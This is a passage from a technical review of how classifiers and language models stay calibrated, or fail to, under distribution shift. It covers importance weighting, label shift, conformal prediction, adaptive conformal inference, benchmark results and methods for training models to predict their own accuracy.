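4. No method is therefore calibrated in both. A confidence of 0.5 is off by 0.3 in each world, and any other value is off by more than that in one of them.

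A million more scans without diagnoses would not help, because they would fit both worlds equally well. The hospital also can't fall back on stating the overall rate of the disease for everyone, because it doesn't know that rate.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the old distribution and of the distribution of the new inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. That also requires assumptions strong enough to determine exactly how likely each answer is given each new input.

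The same paper proposes a practical method for estimating accuracy without new labels. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases, then uses the share of new cases above that threshold as the estimate. On standard image and text datasets, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it would give the same estimate in worlds A and B, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. Its results show that it suits the shifts in those datasets, and users have to judge whether their own shift is similar.

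A system can also hedge by outputting a set of possible answers, but without assumptions the sets become nearly useless. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves this using a case where the new answers are unrelated to the inputs and all possible answers are equally common. To contain the truth 90% of the time in that case, a set has to include 90% of the possible answers on average, such as nine out of ten possible diagnoses. A method that can't distinguish this case from a more favourable one will produce equally large sets in both.

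Each positive result drops a premise of the argument. Reweighting methods assume a kind of shift that rules out one of the worlds. Distance-based bounds limit how much the new data can differ from the old. Adaptive methods receive the new answers one at a time.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. This rules out world B, because a shadow that indicated disease 80% of the time at the hospital must do the same at the clinic. The old diagnoses still apply, and the hospital only has to weight them to match the clinic's mix of inputs.

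Importance weighting does this by giving each old case the weight w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is how much more common its input x is in the new data. For any loss ℓ, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

E_new[ℓ] = Σ p_new(x) · p(y|x) · ℓ(x,y) = Σ p_old(x) · p(y|x) · w(x) · ℓ(x,y) = E_old[w · ℓ].

The left side is the average loss on the new data, and the right side uses only old cases and their weights. The two sides are equal because p(y|x), the probability of an answer given the input, is the same in both datasets.

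Suppose 90% of the old patients were adults and 10% were children, while the new clinic sees equal numbers of each. Each adult in the old data gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each child gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the system always states 90% confidence but is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children, its accuracy on the old patients is 87%. Its weighted accuracy is 75%, so before anyone at the clinic has a diagnosis, the hospital can find out that the system will be overconfident there by 15 percentage points.

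Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, use the same weights for recalibration, choosing the temperature (or another setting) that minimises the weighted loss. In their simulated data, a model recalibrated on the old data without the weights was underconfident when it gave new cases a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, because nearly all of those cases were positive. Recalibration on old data can leave a model worse calibrated on new data than no recalibration at all.

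Importance weighting requires overlap: every kind of input in the new data must also have occurred in the old. If the hospital never scanned an infant, p_old is zero for infants and their weight is undefined. The covariate shift assumption implies that an infant's risk is the same at both places, but nobody observed that risk at either. When an input never occurred in the old data, any answer to it is consistent with the assumption, a fact that *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) uses in an impossibility proof. Worlds A and B are both possible again, at least for infants.

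Old inputs can be similar to new ones without overlapping them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an example by Ben-David and colleagues in which covariate shift holds and the old and new inputs are almost indistinguishable by a standard measure, yet the best classifier for the old data fails completely on the new data.

Even with overlap, a few cases can carry almost all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information remains. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000 old cases have a weight of 100 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1. The weights sum to 1,099 and their squares sum to about 100,010, so the effective sample size is 1,099²/100,010, or about 12, and the hospital's large archive provides little evidence about the new clinic. If the system's accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 1,000 equally weighted cases has a standard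 error of about 1 percentage point, while one from 12 cases has a standard error of about 12 points.

Small shifts in many variables have the same effect. If independent yes-or-no features were each "yes" in 50% of the old cases and are "yes" in 70% of the new ones, each feature divides the effective sample size by 1.16. With 20 such features, 1,000 cases give an effective sample size of about 51, and with 50 features even 100,000 cases give only about 60. Photographs and texts have far more features. Pampari and Ermon therefore estimate the weights from a condensed representation of each image, which they train to look similar for old and new data. This makes the weights more stable, but the representation has to keep the information that determines the answer.

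The weights have to be estimated because nobody knows p_new and p_old exactly. A common method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios. If that classifier is poorly calibrated, the correction will be inaccurate.

### Label shift

Under label shift, only the frequency of each answer changes. Suppose half of the hospital's old patients were ill, and a test was positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. At the new clinic, 68% of patients test positive. If π is the share of ill patients there, then

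0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.68,

which gives π = 0.8. The hospital has found the new rate of illness without a single new diagnosis.

The weights now depend on the answer instead of the input. They are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for ill patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for healthy ones, so the odds of illness after a positive test quadruple from 4:1 to 16:1, and the calibrated probability rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) prove the corresponding guarantee for prediction sets. If the true weights are known, weighted conformal sets contain the right answer at least as often as the chosen rate, for any number of calibration cases. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the data used to estimate them grow. In their experiments, ordinary conformal sets fell short of the chosen rate after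 a label shift. Weighting largely corrected this, though estimated weights did slightly worse than true ones on wine-quality data.

Correcting for label shift requires overlap in the labels, because a disease that never appeared in the old records cannot be given a weight. The test must also be positive at different rates in ill and healthy patients. If it were positive for half of each group, half of the clinic's patients would test positive whatever the rate of illness.

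The clinic's figures are equally consistent with covariate shift, where a positive test still means an 80% chance of illness but more patients test positive. The same data therefore support a confidence of 0.80 or 0.94, depending on which kind of shift is assumed. Garg and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the shift is one of these two kinds cannot always use the old labelled data and the new inputs to tell which one it is.

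Choosing between label shift and covariate shift requires knowing what causes what. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider label shift reasonable when diseases cause symptoms, for instance during a pandemic. If the clinic differs only in the ages of the people it invites for screening, covariate shift may be more plausible. Neither assumption fits when a harmless dust causes the same shadows as the disease.

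*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a theorem that covers every kind of shift with overlap, including changes in what an input means. The theorem requires the ratio of the new to the old probability for every combination of input and answer. Estimating that ratio normally takes new cases with known answers, which the hospital lacks.

### Conformal prediction

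The most common version of conformal prediction, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a courier company that predicts delivery times and wants 90% of deliveries to fall within the stated range:

1. Train the model on some of the past deliveries and set aside others, say 99, for calibration.
2. Compute the model's error on each of the 99 in minutes, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the accepted rate of misses, n is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
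4. If the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes, state every new prediction as plus or minus 12 minutes.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new delivery's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is very poor, but the range will then be wide. The method also handles sparse evidence well in one respect. With eight calibration cases, the formula requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the range has to be infinite.

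The 90% is an average over all deliveries. If the range is right for 95% of city addresses and 45% of rural ones, and a tenth of deliveries are rural, the overall rate is still 90%. According to *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), guaranteeing the rate for each possible input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or prediction sets too large to be informative. Guaranteeing it for each of a few groups, such as city and rural addresses, is feasible if each group has its own calibration data.

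As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a guarantee that holds separately for each possible answer also protects against any label shift. If the sets contain the truth for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, they contain it for 90% of all patients, whatever the rate of illness. This guarantee makes the sets larger and requires at least nine calibration cases for each answer.

When the shift is known, conformal prediction can use the weights described above. Each old error counts in proportion to its weight, and the new case's own weight counts as an infinitely large error. The sets therefore become uninformative for new cases about which the old data provide little information. With the 1,000 cases whose weights add up to 1,099, a new case with a weight above about 122 has more than a tenth of the combined total, so a 90% set has to include every possible answer.

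When nobody knows the form of the shift, a bound can still limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that for independent cases

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σᵢ wᵢ · TVᵢ.

Coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth. The analyst fixes the weights wᵢ in advance, scaled so that they and the new case's weight add up to 1. TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of old case i and the new case. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. If 70% of deliveries were on time last year and 60% are this year, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

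For α = 0.1 and an average distance of 0.05, the bound guarantees coverage of 0.9 − 0.1 = 80%. At an average distance of 0.45, the bound is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so it guarantees nothing. This is a simplified form of the bound. Barber and colleagues also give a tighter one, which replaces 2d with 2d − d² for a distance of d and still guarantees about 20% at 0.45. If all the old cases come from one distribution, a direct argument guarantees 45% at the same distance, because the probability that a set contains the truth can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. These are all worst cases, and actual coverage may be much higher.

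The distance compares whole cases, including their answers, so the company can't measure it from new orders alone. The bound is mainly useful for choosing weights when the shift is roughly known. If the distribution drifts gradually, older cases should count for less. If each case has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, and the distance to the new case grows by at most ε per step back in time, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99) = 200ε. A drift of 0.0005 per step therefore lowers a 90% guarantee to 80%, and a drift of 0.005 removes it.

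After a sudden change, the same weights limit the loss to at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of cases since the change, so the limit is 37% after 100 cases and 5% after 300. But they also limit the effective sample size to about 200, however far back the records go. Setting all the old weights to zero would remove the loss but make every range infinite.

Barber and colleagues tested such weights on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target had 85.2% coverage. Shuffling the records randomly, which makes them exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%. With the records in their original order, giving older ones less weight produced 89.0% coverage and slightly wider ranges. A biased sample reduced coverage more than this drift did. In a test on the 2020 American presidential election, ordinary conformal prediction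 used results from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the others, and its coverage was 74.3%.

Other researchers try to correct for shift using unlabelled new inputs. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) has the model label the new inputs, then calibrates on those labels. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how far the inputs typical of each answer have moved. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows how to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled data without first knowing the type of shift. By the two-worlds argument, any such estimate must either be wrong for some shifts or be cautious enough to allow for all of them.

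### Adaptive conformal inference

A forecaster who learns the truth soon after every prediction can do without assumptions about the shift. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. After each prediction, it adjusts the miss rate α that it uses for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 0.1 and a γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next set smaller. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ has no net change only if one prediction in ten misses.

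The guarantee follows from the fact that αₜ can't run away. If it falls below zero, the method outputs every possible answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the method outputs an empty set and is bound to miss. Because αₜ stays between these limits, the share of misses over T predictions differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

whatever the data do. With the numbers above and a starting value α₁ of 0.1, this is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions the miss rate could be anywhere up to 28%, but after 10,000 it must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%.

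The method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, not in any single case. A forecaster that outputs every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have the same 90% coverage but be useless. Just after a sudden change, the method's sets may miss the true answer more than 20 times in a row before they are large enough. A larger γ speeds up the response but makes set sizes less stable.

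The method also depends on prompt feedback, since it can't compute errₜ without the true outcome. An electricity forecaster who predicts demand every half hour learns each outcome half an hour later and makes 10,000 predictions in about seven months. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay a ten-year loan may wait years for the outcome, while it goes on lending with an outdated αₜ. If the bank learns outcomes only for borrowers it accepted, the guarantee doesn't cover those it refused.

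### Confidence far from the data

In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a large class of neural networks becomes more confident about inputs unlike any seen before, if those inputs are extreme enough. The result is about ReLU networks, which are built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged.

Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. An input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and each of the others changes at a constant rate. In almost every direction, unless two classes' scores change at exactly equal rates, the leading class pulls further ahead without limit and its probability approaches 1.

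With two classes and a score gap of 2, the confidence is σ(2) = 0.88. If the gap grows in proportion to distance, then at four times the distance it is 8 and the confidence is σ(8) = 0.9997, though nothing about the new input supports the extra certainty. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing every score by a fixed number only slows the growth. Hein and colleagues also proposed training networks to have low confidence on noise. This helps on inputs resembling that noise, but their theorem still applies to the trained network.

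In a Bayesian reply in 2020, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig showed that for two classes, averaging over a normal distribution of plausible weights, instead of using a single setting, keeps confidence below 1 far from the data. Averaging over only the last layer's weights is enough, which reduces the computation needed. Confidence stays below 1 because the gap between the class scores grows at different rates under different plausible weights, and some weights give the other class the higher score. Very far from the data, every setting gives one class a probability of almost 1, so the averaged confidence is the share of settings that give the leading class the higher score.

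Suppose the gaps are normally distributed across the plausible settings, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at the original distance, and each gap grows in proportion to distance. About 2.3% of the gaps are negative, so confidence approaches about 0.98 instead of 1 as distance increases. The limit is 0.69 if the standard deviation is 4, and above 0.9999 if it is 0.5.

The result therefore guarantees a ceiling below 1, but that ceiling can still be far too high. It depends on the spread of the weights, and hence on the prior and the approximation used to compute the posterior.

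Both results concern numerically extreme inputs, but many shifts don't produce them. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the values in a photograph can't grow without limit. Most language models take their input from a fixed list of tokens and rescale their internal values at every layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. An outdated photograph may look completely ordinary, so the network can be confident and wrong about it without extrapolating.

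### Checking the assumptions

Without labels for the new data, every guarantee depends on an assumption about how the data changed, and the old data can't verify that assumption. For example, a hospital that uses importance weighting assumes that symptoms mean the same thing at the clinic, and adding a thousand patients to the old data wouldn't test this. Adaptive conformal inference avoids the assumption by waiting for the new labels. It makes sense to state the assumption and the reason for believing it before choosing a method.

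The assumption can also concern the pattern of the changes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Calibrated Inference*, treat a shift as the sum of many small random changes that affect all parts of the data alike. With this assumption, they can compare several estimates of the same quantity from a single dataset, use them to estimate the strength of the shift, and widen the error bars to match. They found such a pattern in replication studies and gene-expression data. The model doesn't describe a single large change, such as a new law that changes who qualifies for a benefit.

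New data can reveal a change in the inputs even without the right answers, for instance if the share of children doubles. A monitor for such changes is useful, but the right answers can change even when it detects nothing. If the new law lowers the income limit for the benefit, for example, applicants' incomes may look exactly as before, though some applicants no longer qualify. When a correction fails, the cause may also be unclear. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) does not conclude from the failure of one weighting method that the meaning of the inputs has changed, because poorly estimated weights could produce the same failure.

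A sample of new cases with known answers can directly distinguish world A from world B. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a classical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to turn such a sample into a range for the true accuracy. The 95% range is 0.71 to 0.87 for 80 right answers in 100 randomly chosen new cases, but it widens to 0.44 to 0.97 for 8 in 10.

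*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also recommends a labelled audit when the form of the shift is unknown, and warns that good overall coverage can hide poor coverage of a particular class. Checking each disease separately requires enough cases of every one, which can mean labelling many cases to find enough of the rare diseases. *Audited Conformal Prediction* uses recent labelled cases to train a second model that identifies where the old model is likely to fail, and does not need the original training data.

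The formula that Park and colleagues use assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If the clinic buys a new scanner the month after the audit, the hospital needs another sample.

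## What experiments show when the data change

No method can stay calibrated under every possible change in the data, but experiments can measure how miscalibrated a system becomes under particular changes. Researchers usually fit and recalibrate a system on one dataset, then test it on another that differs in a known way and for which they have the correct answers.

### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of this kind. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The correct labels stayed the same, since a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. They also trained a model to predict clicks from 37 million online advertising examples. To shift this data, they replaced some of the category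 codes with random ones, roughly as happens when old codes disappear and new ones come into use.

They compared an ordinary network with three alternatives: temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted data; dropout, which runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs; and an ensemble of ten networks with different random starting weights. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across all the shifted versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

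| Data | ECE | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

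Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the shift got stronger. Temperature scaling still helped on the images, but less than dropout or the ensemble did. On the advertisements, it was worse than no recalibration.

Recalibrating on clean data can reduce overconfidence on changed data without removing it. Suppose a two-class network assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers on clear pictures but is right 80% of the time. A temperature of 1.6 calibrates it by lowering 0.9 to 0.8. On blurred pictures, the network's confidence before scaling is still 0.9, but it is right only 60% of the time. The same temperature lowers the confidence to 0.8, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. Closing the gap would take a temperature of 5.4, which can't be determined from the clear pictures.

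An ensemble's confidence can fall on blurred pictures because its members disagree more often. Suppose three of these recalibrated networks each have a confidence of 0.8 and make independent errors. On blurred pictures, all three agree 28% of the time, and their average confidence is 0.8. Otherwise, one disagrees with the other two, and the average is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore 0.66, and its accuracy is 65%. Real networks trained on the same pictures share many of their errors, so the benefit is smaller.

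Most of the benefit of ensembles came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong shifts, so the advantage of ensembles doesn't seem to come from size alone. On the advertisements, however, the ensemble ranked the cases better than a single network did, but its ECE was no lower. On handwritten digits, the best method under strong shifts was an approximate Bayesian one that the researchers could hardly get to work on larger datasets.

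All the methods did poorly on inputs from outside the known classes. One test on bacterial DNA mixed sequences from ten classes used in training with sequences from 60 others. Even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the cases where its confidence was 0.9 or more.

### Natural shifts in photographs and scans

Distorted pictures may be a poor guide to the changes that occur in hospitals or wildlife surveys, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They tested mammogram classifiers on images from a different scanner, tissue classifiers on slides stained by a different protocol, and wildlife classifiers on images from cameras in new places. Other tasks involved new patient populations or a change from photographs to other types of image.

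Ensembles again improved calibration under shift, even with only three members. For single models, the experiments also support a simple improvement: adding photographs of textures to the recalibration data, in a quantity equal to about a tenth of the ordinary calibration set. None of the possible diagnoses is correct for a texture, so including these photographs presumably raises the fitted temperature. Temperature scaling with the texture photographs did at least as well as a recent method designed for shifted data. After accounting for the photographs, the researchers found no significant differences between the recalibration methods.

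The improvement often came with worse calibration on ordinary data. In the blurred-picture example, a temperature of 3 would reduce the network's confidence to about 0.68, which is 0.08 too high on blurred pictures but 0.12 too low on clear ones.

The same trade-off applies to when an ensemble is recalibrated. Recalibrating each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, but worse calibration on ordinary data, than recalibrating the averaged output. The three-network example suggests why. On clear pictures, where each member is right 80% of the time, the ensemble is right about 90% of the time but its mean confidence is only 0.70. Recalibrating the average would remove this underconfidence, which helps when the pictures are blurred. Adding texture pictures to the data used to recalibrate ensembles often made them worse, perhaps because they were already underconfident on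 ordinary data.

Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained image models were substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from random weights, whichever recalibration method the researchers used. After a further test, the researchers attributed this to pretraining rather than model size.

### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining on the right kind of data does not guarantee the same benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Half were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, most of the others on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output for tasks such as identifying land use. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severity levels.

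On clean images, the encoders pretrained on satellite data and those pretrained on ordinary photographs performed almost equally, with accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.034 and 0.038. Average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell to 0.34 at the third level of cloud and 0.15 at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image, but confidence fell much less. At the third level, the ECE was 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the others.

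Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left these errors at 0.403 and 0.251. In 2019 scaling did better, reducing the error on distorted pictures. It probably changed almost nothing here because the new classifiers were already close to calibrated on clean images, so the best-fitting temperature was close to 1. If so, temperature scaling helps under shift only when the model was overconfident before the shift.

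An ensemble of five classifiers helped somewhat at the third level, but for one encoder, Prithvi, it made calibration worse at the fifth. All five classifiers used the same encoder, which probably limited how much they could disagree. The researchers also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that averages over many possible functions. This roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud, at similar accuracy, but tripled the ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108. If the calibration error under heavy cloud is 0.4 and the Gaussian process halves it, the average error falls only if more than about a quarter of the images are that cloudy. The benefit also does not extend to every network. Ovadia and colleagues had tried a Gaussian process as the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network and found no advantage over their other last-layer methods, which worked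 poorly.

The satellite encoders may have been more overconfident because their output changed less when the images were corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues compared each encoder's output for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. On a scale where 1 means that the outputs keep the same overall arrangement, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and those pretrained on ordinary photographs about 0.61. If an encoder's output hardly changes when cloud hides the ground, the classifier has little basis for lowering its confidence. But the evidence is a correlation among 15 encoders that also differ in size and design. The output of one of them, Panopticon, changed little under corruption, yet it was the least overconfident.

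Encoders' calibration on clean images barely predicted their calibration under cloud, with a rank correlation of only 0.07 between the ECEs on clean images and at the third level of cloud. Swin-Tiny, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, had an ECE of just 0.09 at that level but was only average under motion blur. Choosing a model for its calibration on clean data may therefore be almost the same as choosing at random for cloudy images.

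### Newer designs and underconfidence

Some evidence suggests that the 2019 findings overstate the problem for later image classifiers. In a 2021 comparison, Minderer and colleagues found that the newest classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that calibration worsened less in recent designs than in older ones when the data changed. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference. They reported especially good calibration for networks without convolutions, the small sliding filters that most earlier image classifiers used.

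This agrees with the results for Swin-Tiny and for the fine-tuned models of Roschewitz and colleagues, and it shows that calibration does not always collapse when data change. It doesn't show that accurate models are safe. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the link between accuracy and calibration in that research held mainly among high-performing models and did not generalise across datasets.

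A model can also look well calibrated under a shift because it was underconfident before. ConvNeXt, an underconfident classifier that Hekler and colleagues tested, was right about 86% of the time, and its ECE implies an average confidence of about 77%. If a change in the pictures lowered its accuracy to 77% but did not affect its confidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy would disappear. A larger drop in accuracy would then make the model overconfident. Temperature scaling on clean data would remove the initial underconfidence by raising the model's confidence. The same mechanism could explain why scaling hurt the advertising model, though Ovadia and colleagues did not test this.

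Measuring how much each model's confidence falls as its accuracy falls would separate the two explanations. As the pictures get worse, a model with a safety margin stays nearly as confident, while one that responds to the shift becomes less confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) at a single level of shift can't distinguish them.

### Language models that predict their own accuracy

For language models, a shift usually means a new subject or type of question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn from training to judge their own answers. They trained each of ten fairly small open models to predict its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data to test the models on unfamiliar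 ones.

A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on unseen topics. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because the trained confidence came from a small added component that uses the model's internal activity, not from the model's words. Still, every model improved on every dataset.

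The researchers then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something else that often goes with it. They measured how concentrated a model's answers were by

consistency = 1 − H/ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. It doesn't depend on which option is right. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

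When test questions were close to the training data, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some kinds of arithmetic and tested on closely related ones, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also shifted to following consistency when the researchers tested them on medicine or academic subjects. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence tended to be closer to consistency when the questions were further from the training questions.

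To follow accuracy, a model has to learn from graded answers how often it succeeds at particular kinds of question. That knowledge is of little use on a subject with no graded answers. Consistency depends only on how strongly the model favours one answer, so it is available for any question. The consistency signal emerged earlier in training and carried over to other subjects.

A check for consistency cannot distinguish a consistent error from a right answer. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model can learn a common mistake as firmly as a fact. The trained model gave high confidence to many of the medical questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. To predict a lower accuracy, it would have to detect that its favoured answer was probably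 wrong, and a model that could do so would usually have favoured another answer.

Suppose a model gives highly consistent answers to 100 questions about common drugs and gets 80 of them right. It learns a confidence of about 0.8 for such cases. If its answers to 100 questions about rare diseases are just as consistent but only 50 are right, its confidence will still be about 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. Sampling more answers would not help, since they would repeat the same errors.

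Consistency is still useful. It was the signal that transferred, and its correlation with accuracy on unseen medical topics was 0.81, far higher than that of the models' untrained statements. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

### Confidence in reasoning models

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, studied models that reason at length. They had a model state its confidence twice, once before it started reasoning and again after it had answered. During training, the model attempted each problem several times. The researchers rewarded the early confidence for matching the share of attempts that succeeded, and the later confidence for matching whether the particular answer was right. They trained on about 30,000 mathematics problems and tested the later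 confidence on other mathematics problems and on three sets of questions from outside mathematics: SimpleQA, TriviaQA (general trivia) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The fourth column shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

| Questions | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE before | ECE, accuracy reward only | ECE with CALIBER |
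|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 |

The improvement clearly transfers to new subjects, but not completely. On SimpleQA, the trained model's average confidence was still about a third, although only one in 20 of its answers was right. Its good ECE on GPQA is also less useful than it looks, because the AUROC there was 0.585, not far above chance. Training had lowered the model's confidence on such questions in general, but that confidence was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The mathematics result may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used those test problems to choose which version of each model to report.

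CALIBER also beat four other ways of rewarding calibration in most comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its ECE was 27% to 36% lower than the best alternative's on the three outside sets. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it had the lowest ECE on GPQA (0.025) and TriviaQA, but one alternative did better on SimpleQA (0.374 against 0.399). When the researchers swapped the two targets, the smaller model did slightly better on mathematics but worse on every outside set, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have chosen the version that transferred less well.

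Before this training, the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one on GPQA (ECE of 0.248 against 0.419) but worse on SimpleQA (0.887 against 0.720). The models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't support the idea that a bigger model will correct the problem by itself.

Unlike CALIBER, the method that Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) propose in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* does not need training problems with known answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and a program records only whether the two answers agree. One such result is weak evidence about a question, so the method pools results from many questions. For example, if 200 answers have token probabilities of around 0.95 and the second answer agrees with the first in 140 of these cases, the method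 changes the confidence for such answers to 0.7. Once fitted, it needs only one answer to each new question.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset, and found much better calibration to correctness. They also report that training a new confidence score on the agreement results, instead of only rescaling token probabilities, improved discrimination and robustness. But their mathematical guarantee concerns self-consistency, the probability that another attempt would give the same answer. Among answers with a confidence of C,

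|accuracy − C| ≤ |self-consistency − C| + |accuracy − self-consistency|.

The guarantee limits the first term on the right, provided that the calibration questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. If users start asking about a new subject, a company can easily refit the method because it needs only new questions, not their answers. But the method cannot limit the second term. If the refitted confidence and self-consistency are both 0.7 but accuracy on the new subject is 0.5, the model is overconfident by 0.2, and its answers alone do not reveal this. Yax and colleagues observed this kind of consistent error, and detecting it requires some questions with known answers.

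### When the system changes and the data do not

Confidence can also fail because of changes unrelated to the data. Companies often alter how a language model runs after testing it. They may store its weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), or change the temperature, which divides the model's scores when it generates answers, as in temperature scaling. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested how such changes affect conformal prediction sets.

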